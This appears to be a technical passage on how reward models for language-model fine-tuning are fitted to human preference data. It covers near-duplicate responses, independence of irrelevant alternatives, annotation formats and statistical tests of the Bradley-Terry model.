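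Their remedy replaces the single score with a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the probability of a choice is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2 + \hat\sigma_j^2}} \right).$$

This gives developers a warning sign. The response text explained 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its utility distribution, a pessimistic estimate, also made the reward model safer. With this scoring, a second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values, preferred the harmful answer for 13% of jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard reward model.

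Unlike the probit formula, though, this one has no covariance term $-2\Sigma_{ij}$, so it can represent how much people disagree about each response but not whether they disagree about two responses in the same way. Applied to A, A′ and B, it can match all three votes exactly by giving A and A′ a variance of 0.05 each and B a variance of 1.95, and the means are then in the right order. But the true variances are all 1, so pessimistic scoring would penalize B for a spread of opinion no wider than the others'. The first percentile would be −0.22 for A′ and −2.75 for B, when the true values are −2.03 and −1.83.

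### Copies of a losing response

Near-duplicates can also change the rewards when the votes between them aren't lopsided. Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem, where adding a clone of one candidate changes who wins an election. Procaccia and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. They require that adding a response very close to an existing one, by some measure of distance between texts, barely changes any reward when the data reflect people's true choice probabilities. They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet this requirement.

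Their proof uses three responses, here called X, Y and Z. Of the population, 40% rank them X, Y, Z, another 30% rank them Z, X, Y, and the last 30% rank them Y, Z, X. Each step down costs 2.3 units of utility, and Gumbel noise makes individual choices slightly unpredictable. X has the highest mean utility. It beats Y with 64% of the vote, Y beats Z with 64%, and Z beats X with 55%. Adding an exact copy of Z changes the totals as follows:

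| | X | Y | Z | Copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total win share without the copy | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.91 | – |
| Total win share with the copy | 1.54 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Y now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. The fit treats Z and its copy as two separate rivals, so Y's 0.64 against Z counts twice, while X gains only another 0.45 from the copy. Z and its copy split their comparisons with each other evenly and tie for last.

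Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting. They represent each response as a point in space, using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The weight $w_i$ of a response is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-duplicates divide one region between them, so each gets a small weight. The new method minimizes

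$$-\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i r_i^2 ,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share preferring $i$ to $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. In their illustration the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response appears close to the third, the first two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two neighbours share the rest. If Z and its copy share a weight of one third in the earlier example, X returns to first place.

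Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates if each annotator's utility changes only gradually across the space of responses and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. Both conditions are hard to guarantee. An embedding may place an answer and its negation close together because they share most of their words, and a response in a real preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as a single option, but developers must then decide how similar responses need to be to share a cluster.

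Developers must also decide what counts as the whole space. Most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any sensible answer, yet they count towards the weights. In many dimensions, the region nearest each response is too complicated to measure exactly, so Procaccia and colleagues drew 100,000 random points and counted how many fell in each region. The result is still a win share, not mean utility, but it no longer depends on how many copies of a response are in the data.

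Reweighting doesn't put B ahead of A′ either. If A and A′ each get a weight of one quarter and B gets one half, the weighted win share, which counts each response as tying with itself, is 0.554 for A′ and 0.549 for B. The weights stop near-duplicates from counting twice as opponents, but they leave the 83–17 vote between A and A′ in the data. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its assumptions imply that votes between two responses approach 50–50 as the responses become more similar.

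Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on responses to "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food. It also played three types of annotator, whose tastes followed the pattern of X, Y and Z, with romance as X, art as Y and food as Z. A second dataset added descriptions of restaurants, which were near-duplicates of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as the arithmetic predicts. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed between datasets, and romance also ranked first under a different choice of the whole space. They designed the case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often near-duplicates matter in practice.

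### Two conditions called independence

Adding a copy of Z reversed the order of X and Y. This seems to contradict the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which implies that adding a third response should not affect how the model ranks the other two.

Two different conditions are called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce's condition concerns how choice probabilities compare across menus. The condition in voting theory, best known from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, concerns the rule that combines many people's preferences into one result. It requires the group's choice between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

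*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in an experiment that trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. The simulated population had the same split as the earlier example in which fitted rewards contradict a majority: 60% rank blue first, then red, then green, and 40% rank red first, then green, then blue. When the 2,048 training comparisons involved only blue and red, the model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered "blue". When the comparisons also included green, it almost always answered "red". The population's preferences between blue and red were the same in both cases, so the procedure violates the voting condition.

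Both reward models still satisfy Luce's condition. With unlimited data and a free score for each colour, the model fitted to blue and red alone scores blue 0.41 above red. The model fitted to all three colours scores red 0.31 above blue, as in that example, and predicts the same odds between them whether or not green is available. Luce's condition restricts the predictions of a single fitted model, while the voting condition compares models fitted to different data.

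The two conditions would coincide if people's choices satisfied Luce's condition. The choices would then follow the logit model, and with enough data both fits would find the same gap between blue and red. The reversal can occur only because the population violates the model. Here, 40% of people choose green over blue when those are the only options, but nobody chooses green when red is also available.

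Correlation causes this too. Everyone ranks red and green either both above blue or both below it, which makes them clones in voting theory. Everyone also ranks red above green. Green therefore corresponds to A, red to A′ and blue to B, except that here the near-duplicate beats the original with 100% of the vote instead of 83%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose aiming for a maximal lottery instead of maximizing a score. A lottery is a probability distribution over responses. If we draw one response from a maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, a random person will choose the first at least half the time. If one response beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery always picks it. In their experiment, a model trained by a method that approximates this rule answered "blue" whether or not green was included. The rule would also pick B over A′.

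With X, Y and Z, whose majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery picks X 42% of the time, Y 15% and Z 42%. If we add a copy of Z, the two copies split Z's 42%, and the probabilities for X and Y don't change. But the voting condition does not hold in its plain form. If X and Y were the only options, the lottery would always pick X, so adding Z gives Y a chance it didn't have. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim only a probabilistic version of independence.

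The rule uses the size of majorities and ignores how strongly people feel, so it would leave out the information about Pell Grants that a fifth of the students badly need. It also gives developers a way to write responses, but not the score they would need to rank or filter existing ones.

### Whether shared features soften the effect

Most of these calculations give each response its own free score, but in a real reward model near-duplicates have nearly the same features. The model therefore arguably has limited ability to score A′ far above A, however often raters prefer A′.

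This reply is correct for A, A′ and B if the network can't distinguish the near-duplicates A and A′ at all. It must then give them the same reward, so comparisons between them don't affect the fit. The fit depends only on B's average win rate of 60% against the two, which puts B's reward 0.39 above theirs.

Sharing does nothing about double counting, though. Z and its copy already had equal rewards, so forcing them to be equal changes nothing, and Y still overtakes X. The Paris experiment supports this. Its reward model was a small neural network that scored embeddings of the descriptions, and adding restaurants still moved art ahead of romance. This evidence comes from one prompt, with simulated annotators and a network far smaller than a full reward model. The colour experiment used a full language model as its reward model, but "red" and "green" are different words with no obvious reason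 to share a score, so it hardly tests the reply.

The best support for it comes from Xu and colleagues, who argue that the independence assumption does little harm when annotators compare two responses at a time. In their simulation, 60% of people like one category of message, 40% like the other, and every message in a category gets the same reward. With enough pairwise data, the trained language model consistently wrote messages that the majority liked, even though the two categories contained 10 and 100 interchangeable messages. They also trained a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, to compare short answers from GPT-3.5 with fuller ones from GPT-4. About 70% of the simulated choices favored the GPT-4 answers, and the reward model nearly always scored those answers higher.

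Both tests are easy cases because they involve only two kinds of response. With two kinds and equal rewards within each, only the vote between the kinds affects the fit, and copies can't distort it. Double counting can occur only with at least three kinds, because copies of one kind must help a second kind more than they help a third.

Shared features can even make matters worse. Suppose A′ is A with tidier formatting, and annotators compare A′ with A and B with A, but never A′ with B. A network with one feature for formatting and another for content can match both vote shares exactly by adding 1.58 to the reward for A′'s formatting and 0.57 for B's better content. It would then predict that 73% of people prefer A′ to B, when 44% do. If the same formatting appears in answers to other prompts, the network adds 1.58 to their rewards as well.

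## Choosing what to ask annotators: pairs, a favourite among several, or a full ranking

Developers don't have to show annotators two responses at a time. Someone who has read the prompt can also pick a favourite from several responses, or put them all in order. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for the best of four texts, to spread the cost of reading the prompt over more options. They fitted the logit model to the answers. If an annotator picks $y$ from a menu $\mathcal{Y}$, the loss is

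$$-\log \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{r(y')}} .$$

When annotators pick their favourite of two responses, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. When they pick from three or more, near-duplicates split the choices of the annotators who like them, so each gets a lower reward than its popularity would justify.

### When the popular kind of answer loses

Xu and colleagues work out how bad this can get in a general version of their pet example, with two types of people and two categories of message. A share $p$ of people like category 1. The base model, which writes the responses on every menu, produces category 1 a share $\zeta$ of the time. With $K$ responses per menu, define

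$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K} .$$

Xu and colleagues prove that if $K$ is at least 3 and $p < F(\zeta)$, the trained language model ends up writing only category 2 text as the amount of data grows. This can happen even when most people like category 1.

In the formula, $F$ is the average share of a mixed menu that category 1 occupies. Only mixed menus matter, because a menu with one category gives no information about which category people prefer. If both categories had the same reward, the logit model would predict that people choose category 1 from mixed menus a share $F$ of the time. They actually choose it a share $p$ of the time, so when $p$ is smaller than $F$, the model can only fit the data by giving category 1 the lower reward.

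In the simulation, 60% of people like category 1 and the base model writes it 80% of the time. The table gives $F$ for these numbers and the reward gap that solves the likelihood equation with unlimited data.

| Responses per menu | $F(0.8)$ | Reward of category 1 minus category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| No limit | 0.80 | −0.98 |

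Pairs give the right answer. The value 0.41 is the log-odds of a 60–40 vote. With three responses, $F$ equals $p$ exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply. The two rewards tie with infinite data, and on any finite dataset, which one is higher depends on chance. With four or more responses, failure is certain with enough data. In the simulation, averaged over a hundred runs, larger menus consistently led the language models to write category 2.

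The failure happens because the base model is already good. If it wrote both categories equally often, $F$ would be 0.5 for every menu size and any majority would win. As it writes category 1 more often, the typical mixed menu holds only one category 2 response. That response gets all the votes of people who prefer category 2, while the category 1 responses split the votes of people who prefer category 1, so $F$ approaches $(K-1)/K$. With three responses, $F$ is $(1+\zeta)/3$, so a majority of more than two thirds is always safe. With nine, the majority may need to reach 89%.

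The all-or-nothing outcome depends on Xu and colleagues' choice to multiply the reward by the number of training records, though, which makes the penalty for leaving the base model negligible as data accumulate. With a fixed penalty, the language model would still move in the wrong direction, but how far would depend on $\beta$. A reward gap of −0.30 would lower the share of category 1 from 80% to 75% at $\beta = 1$ and to 17% at $\beta = 0.1$.

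The messages in a category don't have to be perfect substitutes either, because correlation favours whichever option is least like the others. In the earlier bus example, commuters split evenly between any two buses. But a logit model fitted to their choices among all three would predict that 56% prefer the blue bus to a red one if the correlation between the red buses is 0.5, and 62% if it is 0.9.

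DPO has the same problem. It minimizes the same loss with $(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))^\beta$ in place of $e^{r(y)}$, and Xu and colleagues prove that this yields the same language model as the best-fitting reward would. Suppose a menu has two responses from category 1 and one from category 2, with choice shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. DPO then multiplies the odds of category 2 against category 1 by $(4/3)^{1/\beta}$, or about 18 at $\beta = 0.1$, even though 60% of people prefer category 1.

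### The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The earlier comparison of short GPT-3.5 answers with fuller GPT-4 ones was half of an experiment on menu size. Xu and colleagues built two training sets of 800 questions each, all using answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" In one set, every menu held one response from each model. In the other, every menu held one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

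GPT-4 was also the annotator. With probability 0.3, the researchers instructed it to choose the best answer for someone who wanted a concise reply, and otherwise the best answer for someone who wanted to learn more. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether there were two responses or four. The reward model, built on PaLM 2 XXS, was trained on each set for 150 steps of 16 questions, about three passes through the data, and then tested on 1,000 pairs of new responses.

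After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. This is close to the highest accuracy possible, because the annotator's instructions changed at random and the reward model never saw them. After training on menus of four, its accuracy fell below 50%. A reward model that scores the GPT-4 response higher in a share $s$ of test pairs should have an accuracy of about $0.3 + 0.4s$, so an accuracy below 50% means that it ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

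The order reverses because the fuller responses split the vote. On a menu of four, the one concise response gets 30% of the choices, and the three fuller ones share the other 70%, about 23.3% each. The logit model therefore scores the concise response higher by $\log(0.300/0.233) = 0.25$ and predicts that 56% of people prefer it in a direct comparison, when only 30% do. On this menu, the concise response ranks first whenever more than 25% of people want concision. If only 20% did, the fuller responses would still rank first, but their scores would be higher by only 0.29, compared with 1.39 from pairwise comparisons.

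The closing example in the paper contains an arithmetic mistake. An annotator chooses a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the paper claims that under IIA this would rise to 2/3 if there were three informative responses instead of one. Under IIA it would fall to 2/11, or 18%, because the odds of the concise response against each informative one stay at 2 to 3, which makes them 2 to 9 against all three. The figure of 2/3 is correct for the reverse inference, from a menu of four to a pair. If 2/5 of people choose the concise response from a menu with three informative ones, each informative response gets 1/5, and IIA implies that the concise one would win 2/3 of direct comparisons. The experiment also trained on menus of four and tested on pairs, so the mistake doesn't affect its result.

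All three language models are old, and the published result covers one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. Apparently no one has published a replication with newer models. In the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, adding an option also reversed a ranking, but the training data consisted of pairs, so the experiment doesn't test the format of the question. A newer reward model probably wouldn't avoid the problem, since the reversal follows from the vote shares and the loss, and a model that fits the data better would reproduce it more exactly.

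But a different annotator could change the result. The instructions given to GPT-4 created two camps, each nearly indifferent between responses of the same kind, and real annotators may be less clearly divided. A simulated annotator's preference between two responses may also depend on which other responses are shown. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for this in language models used as judges. The test keeps two responses in fixed positions, replaces the third, and checks whether the judge's preference between the first two reverses. The steady 70% in Xu and colleagues' data is reassuring, but it is a weaker check because it only covers totals, not individual choices.

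Asking annotators to pick a favourite among four doesn't always do visible harm. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model on 5,000 such choices to continue stories in a positive tone, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The figure was 86% when the goal was vivid description. But these tasks gave annotators one stated standard, so they had little reason to split into camps with opposite tastes. Such camps are more likely with open-ended requests, which makes picking a favourite riskier there. This kind of data can also come from ordinary use of a product. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent and then train on the one the agent sends.

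### Splitting larger answers into pairs

One remedy is to turn each answer into pairwise comparisons and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. Xu and colleagues suggest it but don't test it. Whether it works depends on what the annotator was asked and which pairs the developer extracts.

If annotators name only a favourite, the usual method is to record a win for it over each of the other responses. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives an example in which choosing $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$ is recorded as $a \succ b$ and $a \succ c$. In the Oppenheimer case, the 30% who choose the concise response each contribute three wins for it over fuller ones, or 0.9 wins averaged over all annotators. The other 70% each contribute one win for a fuller response over it, or 0.7 on the same average. The concise response therefore wins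 56% of these comparisons, as before.

On any fixed menu, response $i$ beats $j$ whenever $i$ is the favourite, and $j$ beats $i$ whenever $j$ is, so the odds between them are $P(i)/P(j)$, the same odds the logit model would have fitted. When menus vary, as in the two-type population, the rewards differ slightly but the failure condition is the same. Category 1's wins are proportional to $p(1-F)$ and category 2's to $(1-p)F$, so category 1 comes second whenever $p < F$.

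A full ranking avoids the problem. The 70% who prefer fuller answers rank all three above the concise one, and the other 30% rank the concise one first. If the developer extracts all six pairs from every ranking, each fuller response beats the concise one by 70 to 30. This works for any population in a random utility model, because a person who ranks by utility orders each pair as they would if shown only those two responses. All the problems of pairwise data remain, including double counting of near-duplicates, but showing the four responses together adds no new ones.

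Extracting pairs isn't the only way to use a ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats it as a series of logit choices, in which the annotator picks a favourite, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the responses from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{r(y_l)}} .$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that when this model is true, fitting it directly and splitting rankings into pairs both converge to the correct rewards, and the direct fit makes better use of the data. When utilities are correlated, the direct fit can be worse. In the Oppenheimer case, it predicts that only 20% of people prefer the concise response in a direct comparison. It treats each last-place ranking as three separate choices against that response, although all three come from one preference for fuller answers. Here the error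 exaggerates the gap but doesn't change which side is ahead. But a lone response facing three near-duplicates would need 59% of people to prefer it to score highest, so it would lose even if a narrow majority preferred it.

The table compares these methods for one concise response and three fuller ones, where the correct share is 30%.

| Question to annotators | How the developer uses the answer | Predicted share preferring the concise response |
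|---|---|---|
| Better of two, one of each kind | Bradley-Terry | 30% |
| Favourite of four | Logit model | 56% |
| Favourite of four | Winner against each loser | 56% |
| Best and worst of four | Every pair the answer settles | 30% |
| Full ranking of four | Plackett-Luce | 20% |
| Full ranking of four | All six pairs | 30% |

Asking for the best and the worst response, known as best-worst scaling, is a compromise between asking for a favourite and asking for a full ranking. *Baby Bear* (2024), a paper on rating text, builds an iterated ranking procedure on this question. With four responses, the answer gives the order within five of the six pairs, all but the pair in the middle. It recovers the 30% here because everyone puts the concise response either first or last.

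In other cases, the annotator's answer determines which pairs are missing, and this can bias the result. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) notes that extracting every available pair from partial rankings can leave an error that more data won't remove, even when people follow the Plackett-Luce model.

Full rankings leave less room for error, but it still matters which pairs are extracted from them. Azari Soufiani and colleagues studied several schemes in 2013, including ones that use only the top or the bottom of a ranking. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) later established which schemes are consistent, meaning that they recover the true parameters with unlimited data. Under Plackett-Luce with equal weights on all pairs of options, a scheme is consistent if it compares the response in each position it uses with every response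 below it, even if it weights the positions differently. Comparing only the first and last responses is inconsistent, and so is comparing only neighbours, since the favourite is then compared with the runner-up but not with the rest. For the other random utility models in the paper, only a scheme that counts every pair equally is consistent. A developer who doesn't trust the logit model should therefore extract all the pairs.

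InstructGPT used this approach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, to speed up data collection, and that each ranking was then split into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The pairs went into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the method avoids the reversal that Xu and colleagues found, even though its menus were larger than theirs.

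When the developers shuffled all the pairs from the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight comparisons. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses. Each response then went through the network only once, and accuracy on new data improved considerably. Averaging also keeps a ranking of nine responses from counting more than a ranking of four.

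Thirty-six pairs from one person give far less information than one pair from each of 36 people, partly because the one person's pairs share items. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits each ranking into pairs that share no item, which are independent under Plackett-Luce. A ranking of four then yields only two pairs, and if utilities are correlated, even those two are related. Someone who prefers a concise answer to a fuller one in the first pair will probably do the same in the second. The Bradley-Terry fit does not model this dependence, so a standard error that counts every pair as a separate vote will be too small.

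### Two methods that fail even with pairs

Asking annotators only to compare pairs protects reward models and DPO from the menu effect. Xu and colleagues identify two other training methods that can fail even with pairs, because of how they use the language model's own probabilities.

Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model write each kind of message in proportion to the number of people who prefer it. It uses the log-probability that the language model assigns to a message as the reward, instead of training a separate reward model. The loss for a pair is therefore $-\log\big[\pi(y^+)/(\pi(y^+)+\pi(y^-))\big]$, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If 60% of people prefer category 1, the fitted model is 1.5 times as likely to write each category 1 message as each category 2 message.

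But people judge one message at a time, while the language model has to divide its probability among all the messages. If category 1 contains 10 messages and category 2 contains $n$, the model writes a message from category 1 with probability $(10 \times 1.5)/(10 \times 1.5 + n) = 15/(15+n)$, which equals the intended 60% only when $n = 10$.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also adds a penalty, but its loss is $\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log[\pi(y^+)/\pi(y^-)]\big)$, which reaches zero once the preferred message is $e^\delta$ times as probable as the other. With a 60–40 split, the loss is lowest when each category 1 message is $e^\delta$ times as probable as each category 2 message. This larger factor delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The table leaves out the penalty and sets $\delta = 1$.

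| Messages in category 2 | Category 1 under inclusive learning | Category 1 under SLiC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

DPO avoids this because it uses the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. When an idea has many paraphrases, the base model also spreads its probability thinly across them, so the number of paraphrases cancels. Xu and colleagues predict that inclusive learning and SLiC will favour long messages, since there are many more ways to phrase a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one. They support this with a proof and, for inclusive learning, a simulation, but they don't test it on a trained language model. The proof also assumes that all messages in a category are equally probable, which isn't true of real text.

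### What each format costs annotators

Pairs and full rankings split into all their pairs lead to the same rewards with unlimited data, so the choice between them depends mostly on annotators' time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed crowd workers who saw lists of $n$ words. Choosing the most positive word took about $4.01 + 0.63n$ seconds, and ranking the whole list took about $-0.32 + 4.41n$ seconds. Both times include marking words as positive or negative.

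| Words shown | Choose a favourite | Full ranking | Pairs from the ranking | Ranking time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 s | 8.5 s | 1 | 8.5 s |
| 3 | 5.9 s | 12.9 s | 3 | 4.3 s |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 17.3 s | 6 | 2.9 s |
| 9 | 9.7 s | 39.4 s | 36 | 1.1 s |

Time per pair makes long rankings look better than they are, because the pairs in a ranking overlap. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues instead measure the expected information gained per second about the classifier they want to learn. By this measure, ranking beat choosing a favourite at every list length, and longer rankings were better up to the maximum of ten words. The best length for choosing a favourite was three words. These results assume that people follow the logit and Plackett-Luce models, which understate how much the answers within one ranking repeat each other when tastes are correlated. The results also depend on response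 times, and under another set of assumed times, the best question was a choice between two words.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a source document. The average rose to only 455 seconds when they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. Most of the effort evidently goes into reading and weighing the answers, so a second question about the same texts adds little time.

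This favours rankings when the prompt is long and the responses are short. Suppose annotators spent half of those 419 seconds on the question and its source document, and the rest on the two answers. Reading the document and ranking four answers would then take about ten and a half minutes, compared with 21 minutes for three separate comparisons with new documents. The ranking would yield six related pairs, and the separate comparisons three votes on different prompts. Ranking saves much less time if annotators spend most of it on the responses.

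Adding more responses per prompt also helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied this for the test sets that developers use to judge a finished reward model. Simulated annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry model sorted the responses to each prompt, with the total number of comparisons fixed. More responses per prompt made test accuracy a better guide to the results of best-of-$N$ sampling, but on a limited budget the benefit soon faded. Language models trained with reinforcement learning showed no significant benefit.

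Fatigue is harder to assess. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' participants answered about 20 questions of each type, and their model assumes that tiredness doesn't affect the answers, which they acknowledge may be false. To rank nine long responses, an annotator has to remember all of them, and errors are probably most common in the middle of the ranking, where the differences are small. Even simple comparisons of long text are unreliable. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, agreement between annotators was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The InstructGPT annotators agreed about 73% of the time. Neither figure shows whether longer rankings make people less consistent.

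For a developer fitting a Bradley-Terry model, rankings of about four responses, split into all their pairs, are a reasonable default when prompts are long. Otherwise, plain pairs are simpler. Favourites from larger menus are a poor choice for that model, although they are quick to collect. In the word experiment, adding a third option to a pair added only about 0.6 seconds to the choice. The way votes divide among three options also carries information about correlation, but the logit model cannot use it.

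## Testing whether a dataset violates independence

An ordinary preference dataset, however large, usually can't show whether the logit model is wrong and needs replacing. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, point out that choices can violate IIA only if the menus connect options in a closed loop. Comparing A with B, B with C and C with A makes a loop, as does offering A and B as a pair and then again alongside C. If every response appears in only one comparison, there are no loops, and the model can reproduce any vote shares exactly by giving each response its own score. To test the model, developers must show annotators the same responses in different menus.

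### Pairs alone

Let $p_{ij}$ again be the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds $\ell_{ij} = \log(p_{ij}/p_{ji})$ are a difference between two rewards, and around any three responses the rewards cancel, so

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0 .$$

Response A, its near-duplicate A′ and the independent response B again have mean utilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, with a correlation of 0.95 between the utilities of A and A′. The odds that B beats A are 1.76 to one, and the odds that A beats A′ are 0.21 to one. Under Bradley-Terry these odds multiply, so the odds that B beats A′ should be 0.37 to one, a win rate of 27%. B actually wins 56% of the time. The log-odds of A′ over A, A over B and B over A′ add up to 1.23, when under Bradley-Terry they should add up to zero.

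A small sample can also produce a nonzero sum by chance. Log-odds estimated from $w$ votes against $l$ have a variance of about $1/w + 1/l$, and the variance of the sum is the total of the three variances. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error of the sum here is 0.39, so 1.23 is strong evidence against the model. In the earlier fit by hand, where the votes split 18–12, 18–12 and 26–4, the sum differs from zero by 1.06 with a standard error of 0.75, so those 90 votes are compatible with Bradley-Terry even though the fit looked poor. For A, A′ and B, about 80 votes per pair give an 80% chance of rejecting the model at the 5% significance level.

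Developers who can afford only one vote per pair can pool many prompts. For each prompt they need an original response, a tidied copy and an unrelated answer, and three different annotators who each judge one pair. Sometimes the three votes form a cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles in the two directions are equally likely for every prompt, whatever the rewards are, because the condition on log-odds is the same as

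$$p_{AB}\, p_{BC}\, p_{CA} = p_{BA}\, p_{CB}\, p_{AC} .$$

If every prompt had three responses like A, A′ and B, about 17% of prompts would give a cycle in one direction and 5% in the other. The comparisons must come from different annotators, because someone who ranks the three responses consistently never produces a cycle.

With many responses, there are many loops to check at once. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test that measures how far the observed pairwise choices are from the nearest Bradley-Terry model, and proves that no other test needs substantially less data in the worst case.

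Failing any of these tests rejects Bradley-Terry but doesn't show that correlation is the cause. Independent normal utilities can reproduce all three votes among A, A′ and B exactly if B's utility varies much more than the other two. Even with equal variances, independent normal utilities fail the tests slightly. If three responses have means 0, 1 and 2 and variance 1, the sum of the log-odds around the cycle differs from zero by 0.15, which is detectable with about 8,000 votes per pair. Annotators may also judge near-duplicates by a different standard, noticing the formatting only when nothing else distinguishes the two texts. The size of the deviation is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

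Passing doesn't rule out correlation either. Debreu's buses pass, because every pair splits commuters evenly.

### Adding a paraphrase

The red bus/blue bus example violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) once the data include menus of three options. A developer can therefore test IIA directly by asking one group of annotators to choose between two responses and another group to choose among those two and a third. The developer then compares the ratio of the first two responses' shares between the groups.

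A paraphrase of an existing option makes a good third option because it is equivalent to the second red bus. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B. Under IIA, adding a paraphrase of A should reduce B's share to a third, but B's share stays at 50% if people treat the paraphrase as equivalent to A. About 160 answers per menu are enough to detect this difference 80% of the time. If the utilities of A and its paraphrase have a correlation of only 0.5, the test needs about 1,500 per menu.

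The probe also works when the new version is better than the original. The table applies it to A, A′ and B.

| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share, A and B only | 36% | – | 64% |
| Share among all three if IIA held | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| Observed share among all three | 7% | 38% | 55% |

Adding A′ to the menu lowers A's share by 29 percentage points and B's by only 9, so the ratio of B to A rises from 1.8 to 7.5. Under independence, that ratio would stay the same. About 75 answers per menu, or roughly 150 in all, would usually be enough to detect this violation, compared with 240 for the test on pairs.

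The developer should assign menus to annotators at random, so that the two groups are comparable, and shuffle the order of the responses. A third group should see an unrelated response of similar quality instead of the paraphrase. If A loses as many votes to the unrelated response as to the paraphrase, similarity doesn't explain the loss.

The same check takes less labelling with full rankings, because one ranking of three responses gives both a favourite and an order for every pair. Under Plackett-Luce, the ratio of B's first-place rankings to A's equals the odds that people rank B above A. In this example the ratio is 7.5, but the odds are 1.8.

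### The Hausman-McFadden test

Economists often have data from only one menu, because every household chooses from the same options. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, devised a test for this case. It requires a logit model in which utility depends on measured variables, such as price. The analyst first fits the model to all the choices, which gives coefficients $\hat\theta_C$. The analyst then deletes one option, along with everyone who chose it, and refits the model to the remaining choices, which gives $\hat\theta_A$. If the logit model is correct, both fits estimate the same coefficients, and they should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

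$$T = (\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_C)^\top \big[\mathrm{cov}(\hat\theta_A) - \mathrm{cov}(\hat\theta_C)\big]^{-1} (\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_C),$$

which in large samples follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient compared.

Hausman and McFadden applied their test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. They expected the two dryers to be closer substitutes for each other than for having no dryer. When they deleted the households without a dryer, 961 remained, and the estimated effect of operating cost almost tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036. The test statistic $T$ was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom. Under the logit model, $T$ would exceed 16.8 only about 1% of the time. They warned that the test jointly checks IIA and the choice of variables, so a poor set of variables can also cause a rejection.

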